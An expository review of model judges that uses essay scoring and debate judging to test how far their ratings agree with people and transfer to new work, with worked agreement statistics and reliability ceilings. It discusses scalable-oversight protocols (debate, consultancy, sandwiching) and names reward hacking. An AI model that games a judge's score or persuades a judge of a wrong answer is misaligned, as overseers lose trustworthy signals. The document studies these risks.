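# Essay grading and debate judging as tests of AI judges: how well they transfer and where they fail

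## Why essays and debates serve as tests of a model judge

A model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that assesses text written by a person or another model. It may score the text, rank it against others or judge whether it is correct. Developers use model judges to compare chatbots and train new ones, and researchers are trying them on student writing. Much of the research on how far to trust these judges uses student essays and debate speeches, because people have already rated thousands of them and researchers can compare a model's scores with those ratings. It is less clear whether a model that judges these texts well will also judge other work well, especially the work of AI systems more capable than itself.

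### What a judge receives and returns

Essay scoring is the simplest case. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 22 language models score essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Each model's prompt (the text given to it) contained an instruction to act as an expert essay rater, a rubric (written criteria for each score from 1 to 6) and the student's essay. The model returned a whole-number score with a one-sentence reason. Essay-scoring papers often also use "prompt" for the question the student answered, which is called the assignment here.

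A holistic score is a single number for the whole essay. Some rubrics instead use trait scores, which rate features such as organization or grammar separately. In both cases, the model acts as an additional rater. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses this set-up, comparing a model's score for each essay and trait with the consensus of the human raters.

A judge can also compare texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, from grading a single answer. For subjects like mathematics, it adds a version in which the judge also gets a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, since ten texts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading can miss small differences, and its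 scores may shift when the judge model changes.

When developers train a model on a judge's output, they often break the rubric into separate yes-or-no criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula. For each criterion k the judge returns true or false, and the reward is

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of the criterion and zₖ is 1 if the judge returned true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and the last. Its reward is 7/10. A criterion with a negative weight works as a penalty: if the same response also triggers one worth −2, the reward falls to 5/10, since the denominator counts only positive weights.

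### Work without an answer key

Some tasks don't need a model judge because a program can check the work, by running code against tests or comparing the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts these with "fuzzier" tasks, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where developers rely on ratings from human experts or models. Expert ratings are expensive and tend to arrive after the model in training has changed. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls rubric-based model judges "indispensable" for work that no program can check, but also lists many ways they go wrong.

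Human rating has a further limit that more money would not remove. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what the human supervisor can do. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but most people can recognize a good one. In a third kind of task, the flaw is too subtle for a person to find even in the finished answer.

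That last kind of work causes trouble for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become its reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

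Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. Scalable oversight is difficult to study because an experiment needs both a system more capable than its supervisors and someone who can tell whether the supervision worked.

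To get around this, Bowman and colleagues adopted a method called sandwiching from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then check the advice.

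### What essays and speeches offer

Research on oversight therefore needs practice tasks that are hard to judge but come with some standard to judge against. Essays and debate speeches fit fairly well. They have no answer key, since two excellent essays on the same assignment may not share a sentence, but people have already rated many of them for purposes other than oversight research. The public part of ASAP 2.0, the collection Rangel and Davalos used, has 17,307 scored essays with a median length of 345 words, on topics such as driverless cars, the Electoral College and the exploration of Venus.

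The best-known set of rated speeches comes from IBM, which collected them to evaluate Project Debater, its system for competing against human debaters. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) turned 631 of them into a test for model judges. The speeches average 614 words and cover 76 topics, and 15 people rated each one. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and six automated systems produced the rest. Some of these systems strung together arguments that people had written, and one generated the whole text with GPT-2, an early language model. The quality of the speeches therefore varies widely, which is useful in a test.

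Sternlicht and colleagues argue that such speeches demand more of a judge than the question-answering and summarization tasks common in earlier tests. The judge has to weigh the strength and relevance of individual arguments, and the coherence, structure and tone of a text as long as an opinion article. That is a good reason to think the task is hard, but a weaker reason to think it is representative, because essays and speeches are both persuasive prose, while much of the work that needs overseeing is of other kinds, such as experimental design.

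Essay scoring is also cheap. Rangel and Davalos estimate that scoring 1,000 essays costs between 12 cents and $7.20 at list prices, depending on the model, so researchers can afford to repeat an experiment many times.

### Where the idea came from

Computers graded essays long before language models existed. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, published in 1967 by the educational psychologist Ellis Page, describes a project that began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 surface features, including the number of commas, the number of spelling errors and the average word length. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. Page tested those weights on essays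 by other students and printed the correlations among four human judges and the machine under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" It was not possible to tell from the correlations which judge was the machine.

Page acknowledged that the program measured the quality of writing only indirectly. His project used "trin" for a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for something a computer could count that tended to go with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The program used only proxes and largely ignored the order of words and sentences, so a student could have shuffled the sentences of an essay and received much the same grade. The project was then shelved. Students still wrote by hand and nobody owned a personal computer; "the technology was not there", as Page told Education Week (1995).

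Debate entered AI safety research with a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI. In a debate protocol, models argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right or whether a proposed answer is correct. In the original version, two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and each model trains to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, without surveying every possible destination.

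The paper also offers a mathematical analogy in which the human is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly the standard for a practical computation. If this algorithm checks one model's answer directly, it can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody supplies them. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a practical amount of memory, however long they take. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Similarly, a novice at Go can see who won a professional game without being able to evaluate the moves. The result assumes ideal play and a judge that makes no mistake at the final step, and the paper makes clear that real people and models might not meet these assumptions.

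Irving and colleagues already expected a shortage of human judges. They suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Testing whether a second debater helps requires a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues to a judge for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, with a persuasive adviser whom the judge has no reason to trust. Consultancy also resembles everyday use, since a user typically reviews one model's answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a single model for that reason.

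The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tried using GPT-4 in place of human raters. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, where measuring overlap with a reference text is useless. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another, and the practice spread quickly.

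### Three uses of the same material

Papers on essays and debates use this material in three ways, and evidence that supports one of them may do little for the others.

One use of essays and debates is to benchmark judging ability. Sternlicht and colleagues ran 23 models on the IBM speeches to learn which judge well and how their scores differ from people's. The texts in such a benchmark should resemble what the judge will later assess.

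Rated texts can also be used to train a model to judge better. *ArgBench* (2026) gathers 46 tasks in analysing and assessing arguments, for both training and testing models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suggest some training on debates for judges that were previously trained mostly to answer questions directly. With such training, it matters whether what the model learns also applies to texts unlike those in the training set.

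In their own experiments, though, Kenton and colleagues use model judges mainly as stand-ins for people. The protocols they test are meant for human supervisors, but they use weaker language models as judges to save money and time. Their study made about five million model calls, far more than any panel of volunteers could manage, and they list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

A model standing in for a human judge should make roughly the mistakes a person would make. If it rejects a false argument that would have fooled most people, it is judging well, but it is a worse stand-in because the experiment will make the protocol look safer for human supervisors than it is.

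### A good speech and a right answer

Judging a debate can mean rating how well a speech argues its side or deciding whether the motion is true. The people who rated IBM's speeches scored, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech to support the topic". A rater who firmly opposes genetic engineering can still give a 5 to a speech on the topic "We should further exploit genetic engineering", and nobody has recorded whether that motion is true. Similarly, a grader who gives a high mark to an essay on the Electoral College isn't deciding whether the United States should keep it.

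Oversight experiments test whether a judge can identify correct answers. Kenton and colleagues built their debates on questions with known answers and counted the judge as correct only when it chose the right one. Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The two kinds of judgment will often agree, since good arguments are easier to find for true claims. They differ when the better speaker is wrong, and the protocols produce such cases deliberately. A debate over two fixed answers always assigns one model the wrong answer, and consultancy does so half the time. A judge that rewards fluency and confident organization might do very well on the IBM speeches and believe the wrong debater for the same reason.

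### The case in six premises

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, reviewed the reasons that researchers give for using model judges and found four recurring assumptions: that models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they are cheap. The last two are the easiest to grant. Getting from good results on essays and speeches to trust in a judge that supervises advanced AI takes more than the other two, and the steps are these:

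1. Human ratings are a reliable standard. People who rate the same essay or speech agree well enough, and for good enough reasons, that their scores measure how good it is.
2. Models reproduce those ratings on new essays and speeches, including ones on assignments and topics that played no part in building the judge.
3. Success there carries over to other judging tasks. The general term for this is transfer.
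4. The agreement comes from assessing quality, rather than from features such as length or polish that often accompany it. Specialists in testing call this construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure.
5. The ability extends to telling right from wrong when a stronger model argues, including when that model argues for the wrong answer.
6. The ability survives training against the judge. A model that trains to raise its score improves at the task, instead of finding ways to score higher without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking.

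If all six hold, developers can use a judge's score as an oversight signal where no answer key exists, to accept or reject another model's work or to train that model.

Less ambitious uses of a model judge depend on fewer of the premises. A school that only wants to mark its own students' essays doesn't need the claims about stronger models or training, provided that students don't learn to tailor their writing to the judge. A developer who trains a more capable model on the judge's scores needs all the premises. If one of them fails, model judges might still be fit for oversight, but someone would have to show it with evidence other than essays and debates.

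## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

The case for model judges starts from the premise that people who rate the same text agree well enough for their scores to serve as a standard. Researchers check this with the same statistics they use to compare a model with a person. These statistics measure different things, so which of two judges looks better can depend on the statistic a paper reports.

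### Four essays and five statistics

Suppose people give four essays scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Judge A gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is the right order but two points too low for each essay. Judge B gives them 4, 3, 6 and 5. Its average score matches the human average, but it reverses the order of the two weaker essays and of the two stronger ones.

Exact agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same score. It is zero for both judges here because it counts a one-point miss the same as a five-point miss. Exact agreement can also be high by chance. If human raters pass 80% of essays, a judge that passes every essay agrees with them 80% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses the term "kappa deflation" for the gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. Some researchers also count scores within one point of each other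 as agreement. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) does this partly because human raters were often inconsistent by a point. On that measure, Judge B gets 100% and Judge A still gets zero.

Mean absolute error is the average size of a judge's errors, which is 2 points for Judge A and 1 for Judge B. It doesn't show their direction, so researchers often report the average signed error too (−2 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B). It also doesn't correct for chance. A judge that gave every essay a 4 would be off by 1 point on average, the same as Judge B.

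Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores for text i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Judge A has a correlation of 1 and Judge B has a correlation of 0.60. Adding two points to all of a judge's scores, or doubling them, does not change the correlation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* that a correlation can therefore be high while the scores are far apart.

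Kendall's tau depends only on order. It takes every pair of texts and compares the number C that both raters put in the same order with the number D that they put in opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs a judge orders as human raters do, minus the number it orders the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. Four essays make six pairs. A judge that orders all six as the raters do has a tau of 1, while one that orders four the same way and two the opposite way has a tau of (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Researchers use variants of the formula when ratings contain ties.

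Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual statistic in essay scoring. It corrects for chance and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. *DSBench* (2024) gives the formula in the form used for an essay-scoring competition:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

N is the number of points on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts that received i from one rater and j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, given how often each rater uses each score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

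The (N − 1)² term cancels, so the example needs only squared differences. Judge A's score differs from the human score by two points on every essay, so the average squared difference is 4. Pairing every human score with every Judge A score, regardless of essay, gives 16 combinations with an average squared difference of 6.5. QWK is then 1 − 4/6.5, or about 0.38. For Judge B the two averages are 1 and 2.5, so QWK is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.60.

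| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | Size of the misses; agreement by luck |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 1 | Direction of the misses; agreement by luck |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | Differences in level and spread |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 | Everything except order |
| QWK | 0.38 | 0.60 | Whether order, level or spread is at fault |

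An approximation in Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, separates the things that QWK mixes together:

κ ≈ r × 2σ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each rater's scores. The fraction equals 1 when the two raters have the same average and standard deviation, and gets smaller as these differ more. For Judge A it is 2.5/6.5, so a perfect correlation gives a QWK of 0.38. For Judge B it is 1, so QWK equals the correlation.

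QWK also depends heavily on which texts are in the sample. Judge B misses every essay by one point. Its QWK is 0.60 on all four essays together, but −1 on the two weaker essays alone and −1 on the two stronger ones alone. A small error lowers QWK more when the range of quality is narrower. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that dataset size, uneven score distributions and scale length can all make QWK unstable or misleading. That is a reason for caution with the conventional labels in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), where 0.6 to 0.8 counts as "substantial" agreement on any dataset.

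Exact agreement can change much more than QWK. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B matched the human score on 17% of essays with a short prompt and 47% with the full rubric, while QWK rose only from 0.53 to 0.60. With the short prompt, the average miss was 0.73 points. A whole-number score that misses is off by at least one point, so some of the model's scores must have been fractional and could not have matched a human score exactly.

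### Ranking and level

Which judge is better depends on what the scores are for. If a teacher is awarding a prize for the best essay, only Judge A picks the right one. If the pass mark is 5, Judge B gets all four decisions right, while Judge A fails every essay. Tau suits picking a winner, but a statistic that is sensitive to the level of the scores, such as QWK, is a better guide for pass/fail decisions.

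It is not a perfect guide, though. With a pass mark of 4, each judge gets two essays wrong. Anyone who needs a pass mark should also measure agreement on pass-or-fail decisions, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, does.

Judge A's error is easier to fix, because adding two points to each of its scores makes them identical to the human scores. No fixed adjustment to Judge B's scores will put the essays in the right order.

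Sternlicht and colleagues tested models on IBM's debate speeches and found that Llama-3.1-8B had a higher weighted kappa with human raters than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but a lower tau. They attribute such reversals to score distributions, since the stronger models often ranked speeches much as people did but gave systematically lower scores.

Judges whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

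Judged against the human scores, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli then shifted the model's scores by a fixed amount, estimated from 100 human-scored essays. Wrong failures fell to 10%, but 16% of the essays now wrongly passed. Each essay had only one human score, so human error could explain part of the remaining 26% of wrong results. A check on English essays with two trained raters suggests that human error isn't the main explanation for the uncorrected results. Measured against one rater's scores, the uncorrected models wrongly failed a median of 66% of the essays, while the other rater wrongly failed 4%.

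Correcting a judge's scores by a fixed amount works only if the judge is equally harsh on weak and strong essays. On two of the four English assignments, the models were harsher on stronger essays. The size of the correction can also change when a developer updates a model. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points. A school that switched models between two exams would have seen what looked like a sharp decline in its students' writing.

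Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable but not more accurate, because the repeats share the same bias.

### How well people agree

Rater reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from who rated them. The simplest evidence for it is agreement between two people who score the same essays independently.

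Uto calculated the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between human raters for two public essay collections. ASAP, an earlier collection related to ASAP 2.0, has eight assignments with two human scores per essay. Its average QWK is 0.75, ranging from 0.63 to 0.85 across assignments. ELLIPSE contains essays by people learning English. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay for six traits, including grammar and vocabulary, and the average QWK between raters is 0.50. Li and colleagues cite 0.70 as the QWK that testing specialists prefer between an automated scorer and a person, which is higher than the average between ELLIPSE's human raters.

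Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for some essay collections and badly for others, at least when the standard is a single person's score. This makes it risky to compare judges across datasets. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* that the usual statistics depend on the quality of the human ratings, so a judge can look worse simply because the human raters were less consistent.

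### The ceiling that unreliable ratings impose

Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of exam scores, makes this effect precise. It splits a rater's score X into a true score T and an error e, so that X = T + e. The true score is the average an essay would get from all the raters who might have scored it, and the error is assumed to be unrelated to it. Reliability is then

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²)

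where σ_T² and σ_e² are the variances of the true scores and the errors. If two raters make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their scores equals ρ.

Errors weaken any correlation that researchers can observe. The usual name for this is attenuation, and the formula is

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_J × ρ_H)

where r_true is the correlation between the two sets of scores without error, ρ_J is the reliability of the judge's scores and ρ_H is that of the human ones. Now take a perfect judge, which returns the true score every time. Both r_true and ρ_J are 1, so the observed correlation is √ρ_H. The same result follows directly from the definitions: the covariance of T with T + e is σ_T², and dividing it by the two standard deviations leaves σ_T/σ_X, which is √ρ_H.

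On two of the ASAP assignments, human raters agree with each other at a QWK of 0.72. If one rater's reliability is 0.72, the highest correlation any judge can be expected to show with that rater is √0.72, or about 0.85, so a judge that reaches 0.80 is close to that limit. With a reliability of 0.50, as for the ELLIPSE traits, the limit is about 0.71.

Averaging several raters' scores raises the ceiling on a judge's correlation with them, because the raters' independent errors partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average of k raters is kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. When ρ is 0.72, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 0.84 and averaging fifteen gives 0.97, for ceilings of about 0.91 and 0.99.

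All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Uto notes that averaging doesn't remove a bias that raters share, and the real ceiling on agreement with true quality may be lower than the formula implies. If all fifteen raters of an essay are too impressed by its long words, they will agree closely on a score that is too high.

### One rater or fifteen

Papers often report that a model judge "matches human raters", but the strength of this claim depends on whether the judge matches one rater or the average of several. If a single rater's reliability is 0.72, a judge exactly as error-prone as one person will have a correlation of about 0.72 with another individual. This is the same as the correlation between two people, so the judge matches one human rater. Its correlation with the average of fifteen people, which has a reliability of 0.97, will be √(0.72 × 0.97), or about 0.84,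 while a perfect judge would reach 0.99. A judge can therefore match one rater and still make large errors, and these errors can be larger when the raters are less reliable.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) reports an extreme case of raters who disagree individually but whose average is reliable. About 80 trained raters scored each of 140 short speeches, most by learners of English. For fluency, the average correlation was only 0.39 between two raters and 0.62 between one rater and the consensus, yet the average over all the raters had a reliability of 0.98. Uehara's automated scorer, which combines measurements of speech timing with a language model's rating, had a correlation of 0.82 with the consensus. This was higher than 81% of the individual raters achieved, but well below the ceiling of 0.99.

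Sternlicht and colleagues used both kinds of comparison on the IBM speeches. For kappa, they took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and compared the new agreement with the original agreement between the two people. For tau, they compared each model's ratings with the average of 15 human ratings for each speech, across the whole collection. The tau comparison is more demanding and less noisy, since any two people rated few of the same speeches.

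An AI judge can look better than it should when a paper compares the judge's agreement with the human average to individual raters' agreement with one another, because the average is a steadier target than a single rater. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. They reanalysed three collections of ratings from software engineering, including ratings of the notes programmers write to describe code changes. The best judges from the original studies all fell below this human baseline overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on them.

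### When raters differ in taste

The ceiling calculation treats all disagreement as error around a true score, which is questionable for essays and speeches. One rater may value an original thesis and another a careful structure, and both can apply their standards correctly. If half the raters give an essay 2 and the other half 5, the average is 3.5. A judge that gives 3 or 4 will agree closely with that average, even though no rater thinks the essay is middling. He et al. argue that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective criteria.

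Recruiting more raters reduces the effect of carelessness and fatigue, and it gives a stable estimate of what raters as a group think. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities of only 0.49 to 0.55 for individual ratings of interpretive texts, but acceptable reliabilities for averaged ratings. When raters disagree because their values differ, adding more raters measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it.

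Detailed rubrics can help where people disagree because the rules are vague. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners agreed less than the models did, with an average weighted kappa of 0.47 against 0.71. Most of the gap came from three answers on a point that the grading regulations did not cover. Without those answers, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. If the regulations had covered that point, the examiners might well have agreed more.

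But a rubric can also produce agreement by specifying an arbitrary answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made five model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. Human raters might respond differently, but the result shows that higher agreement among judges is poor evidence that they have moved closer to the standard people had in mind.

Raters can also discuss the texts they disagree on. Someone who overlooked a factual mistake will probably change the score when a colleague points it out, while someone who finds the essay dull probably won't. Differences that remain after discussion are therefore more likely to be differences in taste, including those among experts assessing philosophical arguments. But a confident rater can sway the rest. Scores given after a discussion are no longer independent, so researchers should calculate reliability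 from the scores people gave beforehand.

The remaining option is to keep the disagreement and report it. He et al. recommend grouping texts by how far people agree and giving a judge's results for each group. A single overall figure hides how much agreement varies between texts. In He et al.'s collection of 400 programmers' notes on code changes, six raters scored how well each note described the change on a five-point scale. They were unanimous on only 8.5% of the notes and at least two points apart on nearly half.

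Grouping texts by how much the human raters disagreed can make a judge look better than it is. Texts are in the contested group because these particular raters disagreed about them, which lowers the measured human agreement there. Any outside rater can then appear to agree with the raters more than they agree with each other. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a held-out person, that person showed the same apparent advantage on contested code summaries as GPT-4-turbo had.

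This kind of reporting requires a dataset that includes the individual ratings. Many essay collections provide only a single reference score for each essay. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* lists this as a limitation of its results because it makes a model's errors hard to separate from legitimate disagreement.

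## Essay scoring on new assignments, datasets and traits

Even where people agree well about essays, a model judge is of little use unless it can score essays that nobody has marked yet. This is premise 2, and researchers test it with several kinds of new material. The easiest test uses new essays on a familiar assignment. A harder test uses a new assignment, and a still harder one uses a new dataset, with different writers, different raters and often a different scale. A scorer may also have to rate a trait it has never rated before, such as how well a student deals with counterarguments.

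### How to build an essay scorer

The older method is to train a model on scored essays. Page's program did this in the 1960s with counts of commas and spelling errors. Newer scorers use a neural network to turn the whole essay into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learn to predict the human score from the embedding.

*Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training* (Bexte, Ding and Horbach, 2025) uses a variant that compares essays in pairs. The model builds on Longformer, a small language model for long texts, and is trained to predict the difference between two essays' scores. To score a new essay, it compares the essay with 25 others that already have scores. If one of these has a 4 and the model predicts that the new essay is 1.5 points worse, that comparison gives 2.5. The final score is the average of all 25 results.

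The newer method, called zero-shot scoring, needs no scored essays. A general-purpose language model receives a rubric and an essay, as in Rangel and Davalos's experiment, and returns a score. Nobody has trained the model on that assignment, although its training data may have included published essays. Fine-tuning is a compromise in which developers train a general-purpose model further on a few hundred scored essays.

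Trained and prompted scorers tend to fail for different reasons. A model trained on one set of essays can learn patterns too specific to that set. A prompted model has no such set to learn from, but its standard for a score of 4 may differ from that of the local raters.

### New assignments

Bexte and colleagues used the eight ASAP assignments and PERSUADE, a collection of about 26,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. PERSUADE has 15 assignments, all scored from 1 to 6. Seven of them ask students to draw on a source text, and ASAP 2.0 covers the same seven topics.

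They first trained a separate scorer for each assignment, using 800 essays per assignment for PERSUADE and 560 for ASAP. On new essays about the same topic, these scorers did about as well as people. Their average QWK was 0.75 on PERSUADE, where two human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.74, and 0.77 on ASAP. On the other assignments in the same collection, the averages fell to 0.60 for PERSUADE and 0.44 for ASAP. The larger drop on ASAP may have to do with its scales, which run from 0–3 for some assignments to 0–60 for another.

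Some assignments made much better training material than others. A PERSUADE scorer trained on essays about distance learning averaged 0.69 on the other 14 assignments, while one trained on essays about a "seagoing cowboy" averaged 0.41. Scorers trained on an assignment without a source text also did better on other assignments of that type, averaging 0.69, than on assignments with a source text, where they averaged 0.53.

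Bexte and colleagues suspected that the scorers were learning topic vocabulary. If all the training essays are about a supposed face on Mars, a scorer may learn to associate "aliens" with quality, but the word won't appear in an essay about driverless cars. They therefore trained only on pairs of essays from different assignments. Topic words then differ within every pair, regardless of which essay is better, so the model has to rely on more general features, such as how the essay moves from one point to the next.

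In the most extreme case, this change in how essays were paired raised QWK on unseen assignments from 0.26 to 0.55, with the same number of training pairs. When both essays in a pair still came from the same assignment, performance tended to fall as more assignments were added to the training mix, but with the new pairing it held steady or rose. The new pairing also improved performance on assignments in the training set. Training runs were short to save computing power, so the absolute figures probably understate what this method can do.

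Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, analysed how the main components of cross-prompt essay scorers interact and affect performance on new assignments. They also tried transductive learning, which they present as a starting point. In this approach, the scorer uses unscored essays on the new assignment. This suits classrooms, where a teacher has the essays before marking any of them.

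Larger models seem to need less help. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-27B on 480 essays from two assignments in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Gayed then had it score 12,100 essays from eight other TOEFL assignments. The public version of these essays gives each only a low, medium or high band, so Gayed converted the model's scores to bands too.

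The model assigned the right band to 78% of the essays, compared with 54% if every essay had been rated "medium". Its QWK was 0.70 overall and between 0.68 and 0.73 on each assignment. The model did no better on the two new topics that resembled those in the training set. An earlier study scored the same essays using GPT-3 without fine-tuning and reached a QWK of 0.39.

Gayed's model had scored 0.83 on new essays about its training topics, but on a finer scale, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.70 doesn't cleanly measure how much its performance fell on new topics. The narrow range across eight topics is better evidence of transfer. But only the topic changed, since the essays all came from one exam, with one rubric and raters trained to apply it the same way.

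### New writers, raters and scales

Li and Ng (2024) noted in *ICLE++* that most recent scorers had been evaluated only on a single dataset, ASAP, and they released another collection of persuasive student essays partly to test whether those scorers worked elsewhere. In *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*, Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026) tested eight scorers designed for new assignments on three datasets, both when the training and test essays came from the same dataset and when they came from different ones. Performance was so inconsistent that they consider a single dataset insufficient for building a scorer that generalizes. A high ranking on ASAP is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will do well on other essays.

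Tuning can fail to carry over to new questions even when the rubric and the grader stay the same. *An Empirical Study of Grading Writing Tests Using LLMs* (2025) used writing tests from two classes that shared a template, rubric and grader but had different questions. GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt differed from the grader by about 0.4 points on whether the writing served its purpose, and by nearly 1 point on clarity and on conciseness. Fine-tuning, worked examples and extra instructions brought some large improvements on one class's test but were much less effective on the other's.

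That result is hard to reconcile with Gayed's. One possible reason is that a testing company trains its raters to apply the same standard across questions, while a teacher's idea of clear writing may change with the assignment. A model tuned to one teacher's marks on one test could learn preferences that don't apply to the next test.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model's prompt had the same design at every university, apart from details such as the university's name and its usual distribution of marks. The highest QWK from any model or average of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the best single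 model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan.

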